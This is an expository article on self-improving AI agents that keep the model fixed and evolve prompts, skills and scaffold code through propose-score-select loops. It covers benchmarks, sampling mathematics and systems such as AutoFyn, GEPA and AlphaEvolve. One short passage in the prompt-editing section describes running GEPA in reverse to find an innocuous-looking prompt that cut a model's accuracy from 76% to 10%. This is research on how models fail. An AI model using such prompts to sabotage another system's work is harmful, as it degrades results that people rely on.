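# Improving AI agents by repeated proposal, scoring and selection around a fixed model

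## The loop, and what can change while the model stays fixed

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files or running programs, and uses the results to choose its next action. Developers can improve an agent by training its model further, or they can keep the model fixed and change the software around it, such as its instructions or the tools it can use. Engineers long made these changes by hand, but researchers have more recently automated the work as a loop. In each round, a language model writes a change, a test scores it, and a rule keeps or discards it. Lilian Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, counts the Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2023 system, among the early examples. Papers from 2026 often call this practice "harness evolution".

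### The fixed model and its scaffold

A fixed model is a language model whose weights do not change while the loop runs. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers inside that function, and even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the function predicts text well or produces answers that earn a high reward. After training, the weights normally stay the same however many questions the model answers, and nothing carries over from one question to the next unless other software stores the text and puts it back into the input.

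Such a model only produces text. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is everything around the model that turns this text into work. Suppose three tests in a small software project fail because a function misreads dates that have the day before the month. A developer could paste the function into a chat window, get a suggested repair and try it out by hand. In a coding agent, the scaffold handles the testing. It sends the model standing instructions, a description of the problem and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again. This cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that without the cycle, the system answers once and stops.

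Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. In the date example, the prompt might contain an instruction to read the error message before editing anything. The memory might hold a note on how to start the project's test suite. The tools include a command that runs the tests, and the control logic includes the limit on steps.

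Other researchers divide the scaffold differently. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, notes that the term has no settled definition and proposes eight components. *Harness^2* (2026) also proposes eight and makes each one a file, so that every change to the scaffold is an edit to text or code. One file holds the system prompt, which the model receives on every call. Others hold hard constraints, guidance on tools, or "skills", which are written procedures added to the model's input only when the agent asks for them. There are also small scripts that do in code what the model would otherwise have to reason through token by token. This arrangement suits a loop that edits scaffolds, because a program can write, compare and undo changes to files.

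### Benchmarks, and why one model gets several scores

Researchers compare two agents by running both on a benchmark, a collection of tasks with a common scoring method. For coding tasks, a program usually does the scoring by running tests after the agent stops and recording whether they pass. Three coding benchmarks recur in this field.

- **SWE-bench** consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects, which the agent must resolve by changing the project's code; its widely used Verified version has 500 tasks.
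- **Polyglot**, from the makers of the coding tool Aider, consists of 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages.
- **Terminal-Bench** consists of hard, realistic tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal.

A benchmark score reflects the whole agent, including the scaffold, which assembles the model's input and determines what happens to its output. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists other functions of the scaffold, including preserving work between steps and detecting and recovering from failures. A weakness in any of these can lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), for example, the model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the scaffold OpenCode than in two others. The deficit was associated with replies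 that hit the limit on output length. OpenCode does not continue such replies.

Researchers disagree about how large such differences usually are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. But most such comparisons use a single run of each combination of model and scaffold, and an agent's score varies between runs even when nothing is changed. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. OpenCode trailed on one model, as described above, but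 led a rival by 14 points on another.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter mainly for weaker models. micjm's blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) argues that they do, using data from Ramp, a financial software company. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 9.8 points lower in a generic scaffold than in its own, while the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 0.4 points lower. But Muse Wonder, which ranks about level with Terra on general ability, dropped only 0.8 points. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual tasks, shows the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 69.8% and 92.3% across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1's scores stayed within one point. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, higher-scoring models varied less across scaffolds on one measure (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost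 no relation on the share of tasks with full credit (+0.16).

The best-supported pattern is that a scaffold's effect depends on the model it is paired with. Many automatic loops start from the same premise. Hu (2026) argues in *Self-Harness* that good scaffold design is specific to each model because models behave differently, and that human engineers cannot keep redoing it for every new release. The comparisons above mostly cover finished products for general use, so they don't show how much a scaffold can improve when a loop adapts it to one model and one type of task.

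### The loop in four steps

Most systems use the same basic loop, in which they propose candidates, evaluate them, select among them and repeat. In the version below, the candidates are scaffolds, $M$ is the fixed model and $H_0$ is the initial scaffold.

```
archive = { H0 and its results on the search set }

repeat N times:
    PROPOSE   the proposer reads the archive and writes k new candidates
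    EVALUATE  run M with each candidate on the search set; record the scores
    SELECT    add results to the archive; choose what to build on next

return the candidate with the highest search-set score
```

The proposer is usually a language model too, and may be $M$ itself or a stronger model. The archive often contains more than scores, because a proposer that can read the full record of a failed attempt is more likely to find the cause than one that receives only a score.

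Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, define the score of a scaffold as its average reward over a set of tasks. Number the tasks from 1 to $n$. When the model works on task $i$ with scaffold $H$, it leaves a record of everything it wrote and did, and a reward function turns this record into a number, $r_i(H)$. The score is the average of these numbers:

$$S(H) = \frac{r_1(H) + r_2(H) + \dots + r_n(H)}{n}$$

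The selected scaffold $\hat{H}$ is the one with the highest score on the search set, out of all the scaffolds that the loop has evaluated, including the original. If the loop has tried the candidates $H_1$ to $H_m$, and $S$ is the score on the search set, then:

$$S(\hat{H}) = \max\{S(H_0),\, S(H_1),\, \dots,\, S(H_m)\}$$

Suppose the search set contains 50 broken projects, and the reward is 1 if all of a project's tests pass and 0 otherwise. The original scaffold repairs 20 projects, so its score is 0.40. The proposer writes three candidates. The first adds an instruction to run the failing test before editing anything, and repairs 23 projects. The second adds a tool that lists every place where the project uses a given function, and repairs 26. The third shortens error messages to save space, and repairs 18. If the loop ended here, it would return the second candidate, whose score is 0.52.

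Because $H_0$ is one of the candidate scaffolds, the recorded search-set score of $\hat{H}$ can never be lower than that of $H_0$. A gain on the search set is therefore weak evidence of a better agent. To show that the agent has improved, researchers need a held-out set of tasks used only for the final measurement. Many projects also use a validation set to help decide which candidates to keep. For LiveMath, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in research-level mathematics, Ding and colleagues used 35 questions for the search, 18 for validation and 124 for the final test.

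Published papers do not always distinguish these sets by name. Hu reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the Self-Harness loop raised the "held-out" pass rate of the model MiniMax M2.5 from 40.5% to 61.9%, and those of two other models by about 14 points each. But according to Weng, Self-Harness accepts an edit only if it causes no loss on the held-out tasks. Because these tasks influence the outcome of the search, they are strictly a validation set, and the reported gains may somewhat overstate the improvement.

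### Answers, programs and scaffolds

Loops with this outline can produce very different things, depending on what they select.

An answer loop selects among answers to one task. For the project with the misread dates, the model writes twenty possible repairs, the scaffold runs the failing tests on each, and the loop keeps a repair that passes. This fixes the project but doesn't change the agent, so nothing carries over to the next bug. Sampling many answers in this way is a common form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each task.

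A program loop selects among programs that solve one problem, and usually continues long after the first acceptable version. For example, the date function may now give correct results but take a minute to read a large file. The loop rewrites it hundreds of times, building new versions from the faster earlier ones and discarding any that break a test. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind for discovering algorithms, works in roughly this way. The result can be useful for years, because people will run the function on files created after the search. The agent that wrote it is again unchanged. Program loops differ from answer loops only in degree, because an answer that repairs a program is also code.

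In a scaffold loop, the candidates are scaffolds, and the agent will use the winner on many later tasks. The loop searches for instructions, tools and control code that make the agent better at repairing projects in general, including projects that nobody has written yet, rather than for a single repair to the date function. Evaluation takes far more computation as a result, because scoring a repair means running a few tests, while scoring a scaffold means having the agent attempt every task in the search set. With 50 tasks, three candidates per round and ten rounds, that is 1,500 attempts, plus 50 for the original scaffold.

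Scaffold loops differ in how much they may edit. Weng describes the field as progressing from editing prompts to editing the organization of the model's input and the workflow, then the scaffold's code, and finally the code of the optimizer itself. Of the three systems Ding and colleagues tested, SkillOpt edits only a document of written procedures, Meta-Harness rewrites the scaffold's code, and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) edits prompts, tools, skills and memory together. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that AHE raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 with the model unchanged. Most claims of self-improvement concern scaffold loops, because only they change the agent itself.

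One type of loop can also end up inside another. Ding and colleagues describe how a scaffold loop could produce a scaffold that samples five responses to every question and takes a majority vote. The higher score would then come from test-time scaling, which uses more compute on every future task.

### Training, memory and other borderline cases

Methods that change the model's weights fall outside the definition, even if they involve proposals and scores or the agent generates its own training data. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on selected examples, such as a few thousand correct repairs of date functions. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that change the weights $\theta$ and keep the scaffold $\Sigma$ constant from methods that do the reverse.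 They describe changes to weights as slower and more expensive, with stable effects on everything the model does, and changes to scaffolds as faster and easier to reverse. For example, an engineer can bring back yesterday's prompt by restoring a file. Systems that train the weights and edit the scaffold in the same process are also excluded, because their gains can't be credited to the scaffold alone. A loop that raises its score by switching to a stronger model is excluded too.

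Memory is harder to classify. While repairing the date function, the agent may write down that the tests pass only if the computer's clock is set to a certain time zone. If this note disappears when the task ends, it was part of what Ren and colleagues call the transient state, and the agent's configuration has not changed. If the scaffold saves the note and supplies it in later tasks, the scaffold has changed. *Harness^2* has a file for this purpose, which holds lasting facts about a field of work and is included in the model's input on every call.

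Saving a lasting note is part of a loop only if something also scores the change and can reject it. Some agents accumulate notes without this step. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that meet each task once and must build up reusable experience, as in settings where actions have lasting consequences and a retry may be impossible. Such an agent cannot attempt the same task with and without the note about the time zone, so it cannot directly measure whether the note helped. If a system does run that comparison and deletes notes that fail it, its memory is another part of the scaffold under selection.

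## Why repeated selection can raise what a fixed model achieves

The software around a fixed model usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same model can fail at a task on one try and succeed on the next. A loop that makes several tries and picks out the successful one gets a better result than the model usually gives. A loop that also keeps partial successes and builds on them can improve the result much more.

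### Several tries at one task

Suppose a model repairs a certain bug with probability $p$ on each try, and so fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, then all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is the remainder:

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, ten tries include at least one success 65% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes 22 tries if $p = 0.1$ and 230 if $p = 0.01$.

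Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this effect in mathematics and programming with up to 10,000 tries per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one try. Several tries with a cheaper model could also solve more problems for less money than one try with a better model. Five tries with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for about 11 dollars, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24% for 39 dollars.

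Newer models gain from repetition too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average score rose from 67.6% with one try to 82.0% with five, when the benchmark's own tests picked which of the five answers to keep.

The formula seems to promise much more than this. If every task had a success probability of 0.676, five tries would solve 99.6% of them. The shortfall arises because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Imagine one where $p = 0.2$ for half of the tasks and $p = 0$ for the rest. A single try solves 10% of the tasks on average, but ten tries solve only 45% rather than 65%, since repetition does nothing for the impossible half. For $n$ tasks with success probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the expected share solved is:

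$$1-\frac{(1-p_1)^k+(1-p_2)^k+\dots+(1-p_n)^k}{n}$$

Statisticians call such tries correlated. A failure on a randomly chosen task suggests that the task is hard, so the next try will probably fail too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the simple formula gives an upper bound, and that real benchmarks fall below it whenever difficulty varies. In the mathematics records that Brown and colleagues released, the correlation between two tries at the same problem was between 0.4 and 0.6, all of it due to differences in difficulty, so the formula is a poor fit for a whole benchmark. Bay and Yearick also looked for dependence within single problems, using repeated runs of one small model on 500 mathematics problems. They found a correlation below 0.001, so the formula works well for a single task.

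Benchmark scores therefore also rise more and more slowly with extra tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that on any one problem, each extra try cuts the chance that every try fails by a constant factor. After many tries, however, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a tiny chance $p$ of success per try, and these need thousands more tries.

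A loop may do worse still if its proposer keeps writing variations on one idea, because such candidates tend to fail together.

### Recognizing a right answer

Extra tries are useful only if the evaluator can tell which of them succeeded. Suppose it accepts right answers at a rate $t$ and wrong answers at a rate $f$. Out of all answers, a share $pt$ is right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

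$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

If an evaluator accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on $p$. With $p = 0.1$, 1,000 answers contain 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The evaluator accepts all 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder task with $p = 0.01$, it accepts only 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, and the share drops to 17%. To bring the share back to 69%, the evaluator would have to accept fewer than one in 200 wrong answers. More tries would not raise the share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before.

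Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted, and some could not match a single try by GPT-4o however many tries they had. Later tries were also riskier than early ones, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and the remaining acceptances came mostly from hard tasks. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared.

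Language models used as evaluators still have this weakness on hard tasks. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The system searched for proofs in rounds, and a model-based evaluator decided when to accept one. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. But the evaluator had also accepted its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. A jury of models that graded the proofs independently made the same mistake.

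Without a reliable evaluator, most of the benefit of repetition disappears. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found at least one right answer for 82.9% of them after 100 tries and for 98.4% after 10,000. But when they had to pick one answer per problem without knowing which was right, using either the most common answer or the one a trained scoring model rated highest, the same increase in tries raised the best result only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting selects the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more votes only make the wrong choice more certain. Similarly, when the models that Wang and colleagues tested had to choose among their own five tries without any tests, the average score rose by about 4 points instead of 14.

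### Keeping partial progress

So far, each try has started from nothing. A loop can do more by keeping a partial success and making the next change to it. Suppose an agent needs five separate improvements to its scaffold before it can handle a certain type of project, and each new candidate has a 0.1 probability of containing any given one. A single candidate contains all five with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 tries. If the loop instead looks for one improvement at a time and keeps it when it appears, each takes ten tries on average, and all five take about 50. For $m$ improvements, the comparison is:

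$$\frac{1}{p^m} \text{ tries at once} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{m}{p} \text{ tries one by one}$$

If the improvements can appear in any order, and several can appear in the same candidate, the loop needs only about 22 tries.

This calculation depends on three conditions. First, the score has to show partial progress. If the tests pass only when all five improvements are in place, a candidate with four of them scores no better than the original, so the score gives no reason to keep it and the expected number of tries returns to 100,000. Counting the tests that pass gives more information than a single pass-or-fail result for the whole project. Real scores also vary by chance, which can hide a small improvement or suggest a false one.

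Second, new candidates have to inherit the changes the loop has kept. A proposer that restarts from the original scaffold every round, or drops an old instruction while adding a new one, has to find the same improvements again.

Third, early gains must not block later ones. A loop that speeds up a date function might first find a version that loads the whole file into memory, which is fast on small files. The best version for large files may read them piece by piece, but the first steps towards it make the function slower, so a loop that accepts only higher scores will reject them.

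Revising earlier work also requires a different ability from producing many fresh answers. *Seq@K* (2026) compares the two by giving models five tries, either independent or with feedback after each one. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the gain from extra independent tries was almost uncorrelated (−0.08) with the gain from tries with feedback.

In olympiad mathematics, revising a solution has helped far more than starting again. Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes a proof, then repeatedly checks and revises it. With any of three models, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, an accuracy of about 86%. Choosing the best of 32 separate solutions from the same models gave accuracies between 21% and 38%.

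*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a related workflow in which a model solves, reviews and revises across several sessions. The workflow proved 251 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, compared with 112 in the official result for GPT-5.6. Every proof passed Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so the difference cannot come from an evaluator accepting wrong proofs, though additional computation might explain part of it.

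### AutoFyn: verified progress between sessions

In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) describe AutoFyn, a system from SignalPilot Labs built around keeping verified progress. They designed it to avoid two problems that agents have on tasks lasting hours or days. The text an agent accumulates becomes too long for the model to use well, and an agent that judges its own work may accept a mistake and then build on it.

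AutoFyn divides the work into rounds, and each round begins with a new model session that starts from files on disk instead of the previous conversation. The files hold the goal, the results so far, lessons from earlier rounds, failed approaches and the best solution found. A coordinating agent reads them, chooses the next step and assigns other agents to explore approaches, write plans, build solutions and review them. An external check tests the resulting candidates, and the coordinating agent records the outcome and the evidence for it. At the end of the round, the coordinating agent updates the files and AutoFyn discards the conversation.

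The rule for replacing the best solution so far, $I_t$, with a new candidate $a_t$ is simple. If $q$ is the score, then:

$$I_{t+1} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if the check accepts } a_t \text{ and } q(a_t) > q(I_t) \\ I_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As long as the score is reliable, the stored solution cannot get worse. The agent may still perform worse in later rounds, because a summary of earlier rounds may leave out something important or include a misleading lesson. The rule is also only an instruction to the coordinating agent, and no code enforces it.

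Security audits show the accumulation most clearly, because the check runs each attack against the software and the score is the number of attacks that work. In one audit, AutoFyn found 56 working attacks over 19 rounds. In another, it found 13 by round 8 but did not complete another until round 129.

Proofs are harder to check. On olympiad problems, AutoFyn searches small and extreme cases for a counterexample to any bound the proof claims, and uses algebra software to look for errors in calculations. These checks can reveal a wrong step, but a proof that passes them may still be wrong.

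Hasan and colleagues ran five models on the 2026 olympiad, whose problems came out after every model's training data ended. They compared AutoFyn with the coding agent sold by each model's developer. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it left an essential step unproved. Each proof was graded by a different model from the one that wrote it, and three former olympiad medalists reviewed the grades. All grading took place after the runs ended, so the grades could not guide the search. The totals are out of 42, and those for the last three models are averages over three runs.

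| Model | Developer's own agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

Every model with room to improve did so, and the three weaker ones rose from below the gold-medal cutoff of 29 points to above it. The models' weights did not change, but keeping verified progress may not explain all of the gains. The two types of agent also differed in how long they ran, which tools they had, whether they could look things up and how many agents worked together. Hasan and colleagues did not test these factors separately, and a fair test of the loop would give both types the same budget.

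### What selection cannot reach

Selection can only choose among the candidates that the proposer writes. If a model never produces a right answer to a problem, then $p = 0$ and the formula gives zero for any number of tries. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, an older family with less training on code, solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests after 10,000 tries at each problem. This doesn't prove that $p$ is exactly zero, but if $p$ were above 0.0003 for a given problem, the chance of 10,000 failures in a row would be less than 5%.

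Accumulating progress over several steps extends this limit but does not remove it. A model that would never write a complete proof in one try may still find it in ten steps, if it can propose each step and the evaluator can recognize progress. Problem 3 of the 2026 olympiad still seems to have been out of reach for the three weaker models, which failed to solve it in all 18 of their runs, including the nine that used AutoFyn.

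One response is to train the model once changes to the scaffold stop helping, as in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026). The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full record of each run and rewrites the scaffold around a second model, gpt-oss-120b. When the score levels off, it switches to reinforcement learning and changes the second model's weights. The second model is fixed only until this switch, so the earlier scores show how far the scaffold changes went on their own.

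| Task | Initial scaffold | Best with scaffold changes | After weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics chip (1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (quality score, maximum 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Scaffold changes supplied nearly two-thirds of the total gain on the legal task and four-fifths on the gene data, but only about 1% on the graphics code. Much of the legal gain came from adding a conventional statistical classifier and tuning its settings. On the graphics task, the scaffold loop improved compiler options and error handling, which left the running time at about 12,500 microseconds. After the weight updates, the model wrote code that used the chip's memory differently, and the running time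 dropped to about 1,000 microseconds.

On the gene data, training led to a new step that rounds the results to non-negative whole numbers. This is an obvious improvement, since the data are counts, but the scaffold loop had never proposed it. The example illustrates the ceiling, though it does not show that a fixed model could never have proposed rounding. The weight updates came last and used extra computation, and Hebbar and colleagues do not report what the scaffold loop would have achieved with the same extra computation. The legal result needs particular caution because the training rewards came from the same test cases as the final score.

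Loops can also make progress by combining ideas the model learned in training. The AI company Prime Intellect concluded this after letting agents based on several 2026 models run experiments without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the changes that worked resembled published ones.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and the better result achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also failed to match it, which suggests that these agents have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

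## Proposing changes: what to make editable and how candidates are written

A loop can only select from the candidates its proposer writes, so the developer first has to decide what the proposer may change. The editable part can be a prompt, a file of saved notes, a program that solves one problem, or all of the scaffold's code. The developer also decides what the proposer reads before writing a candidate, from a single number to a full record of every earlier attempt.

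*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of scaffold optimization, defines $J(M,H)$ as the average score that model $M$ would get with scaffold $H$ over all tasks of the intended type. If $E$ is the set of scaffolds the proposer can write, the best result within reach is:

$$J^*(E) = \max_{H \in E} J(M,H)$$

Making more of the scaffold editable enlarges $E$, so $J^*(E)$ cannot fall. But a loop often tries only a few dozen candidates, and most of the additional scaffolds may be useless or broken. A loop that can edit more of the scaffold can therefore end with a worse agent than one that edits a single prompt.

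### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest part to edit. A candidate prompt is usually at most a page or two of text, a person can read the change quickly, and a bad prompt rarely crashes the software around the model.

*Promptbreeder* (2023), an early example, kept a population of small groups of prompts. Each group typically had two task-prompts, which told the model how to solve a problem, and one mutation-prompt, which told it how to rewrite the task-prompts. The loop changed the mutation-prompts too, so selection also acted on the method of making changes.

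GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a widely used method, bases each rewrite of a prompt on a written analysis of what went wrong. It picks an existing prompt and runs the agent on a few tasks. The evaluator returns a score for each task along with any text it produced, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements. A language model then reads the prompt, the record of the run and this feedback, identifies which instructions caused the failures, and writes a new version. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few tasks and tests it on the larger validation set only if the score improves.

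One of the agents in the experiments answers questions that need facts from several documents. The original prompt for its second search only instructed the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. The evolved prompt instructs the model to look for what is still missing, because the first search often covers only one of the things the question involves. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

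Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on six sets of tasks. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per set, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Most of GEPA's attempts only checked candidates on the validation set, and the feedback behind its best prompts came from between 79 and 737 attempts per set. GRPO did better on one set, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

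GEPA can also write a candidate by merging two lineages. If an agent has several prompts and each lineage has improved a different one, the merged agent uses the better version of each prompt. Merging raised the average score for GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.9 to 52.4.

The prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini. Used unchanged, they raised its score from 53.0 to 62.0, about three-quarters of the gain from evolving prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This partly contradicts Self-Harness's premise that good scaffold design is specific to each model. Many of GEPA's prompts contain detailed information about the task, which is probably useful to any model.

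Adding harmless-looking text to a prompt can sharply reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt was a normal instruction with a few irrelevant facts added, such as that honey never spoils, and it reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most failures occurred because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

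### Skills and notes

A loop can also edit a lasting collection of skills, procedures or facts. The collection is still plain text, but it can hold much more than a short instruction, including details the agent learned from earlier tasks. However, the model has to read this text, which costs money on every call and may distract it.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) compared several kinds of editable text in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*. Their system, RSEA, keeps a short strategy, a list of reusable skills and a "playbook" of step-by-step procedures. In each round, the agent attempts a small set of tasks. The same model then reads a mix of successes and failures and rewrites all three parts. RSEA accepts the result as its new best version only if it scores strictly higher on a separate validation set.

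All methods added their text to the same simple agent, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, τ-bench has customer service requests, and WebShop has shopping tasks in a simulated online store. Every method used the same 7-billion-weight model on ALFWorld and the same 30-billion-weight model on the others.

| Method | Text that the loop edits | ALFWorld (success) | τ-bench (success) | WebShop (average score) |
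|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| GEPA | One prompt | 63.9% | 41.7% | 0.415 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | List of workflows | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
| Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) | List of tips that only grows | 66.9% | 40.0% | 0.453 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | One sheet, rewritten during use | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| RSEA | Strategy, skills and playbook | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |

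No kind of text was best on every benchmark. Only two of these methods have results on GAIA, a fourth benchmark that needs web searches. ReAct solved five of the 30 tasks and RSEA solved four.

Many of the differences are too small to rank the methods. On WebShop, every text that RSEA proposed lowered the validation score, so RSEA returned an empty text and its agent was identical to ReAct. The gap between their scores of 0.437 and 0.429 is therefore due to chance. The τ-bench test had only 60 tasks, so Agent Workflow Memory's 10-point lead is a difference of six tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet's drop on WebShop is far too large to be due to chance.

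The gains on ALFWorld came mainly from specific practical knowledge. For tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, RSEA's text included an instruction to use the desk lamp first, and success rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. The format mattered less. In a smaller test, the agent succeeded in 64.2% of attempts with no text, 69.8% with the skills alone, 69.8% with the playbook alone and 68.5% with all three parts.

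Nguyen and colleagues argue that the strict acceptance rule matters more than the kind of text, but their evidence is limited. When they removed the separate validation set, RSEA scored 100% on the tasks used for selection and 66.7% on the test, compared with 67.3% on the test with the rule in place. The rule exposed how misleading the 100% score was, but it barely changed the final agent's test score. Dynamic Cheatsheet has no such rule, but it also differs from RSEA in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

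### Programs: from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Code can do things that no instruction can, such as trying millions of combinations in a few seconds. It also breaks more easily, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. But a broken program usually fails immediately, and if scoring is automatic, testing a candidate may take only seconds.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes FunSearch, from 2023, as its first demonstration of this approach. Suppose the goal is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search starts from a random network and adds or removes one line at a time. FunSearch instead changed a program that draws the network. According to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the best networks are often regular enough for a short program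 to describe, while most of the mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search are not. Searching among programs therefore avoids many dead ends and can require thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

FunSearch could evolve only one Python function of up to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole files with hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. The user supplies a problem description, a program that evaluates solutions, and an initial program with markers showing which parts AlphaEvolve may change. The initial program can be very crude as long as it runs.

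AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps, with many copies running in parallel:

1. The program database, which stores earlier programs with their scores and outputs, supplies one program to improve and several others as inspiration. It favors good programs but also keeps varied ones, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.
2. The prompt sampler combines these programs and their results with background material, such as equations or research papers. It can vary its wording at random, and it can include instructions that a model wrote and that evolve in a database of their own, much like Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts.
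3. One of two language models proposes a change. In the original system, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change to produce a new program.
5. The evaluators run the new program, starting with small or easy tests so that faulty candidates cost little, and the database stores the promising ones.

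The models usually write a change as a "diff", which contains the exact lines to replace and the new lines. For a function that misreads dates, it might look like this:

```
SEARCH
    date = parse(text, order="month-day-year")
REPLACE
    order = detect_order(all_dates_in_file)
    date = parse(text, order)
```

A diff leaves the rest of a long file as it was. For short programs, the model can rewrite everything instead.

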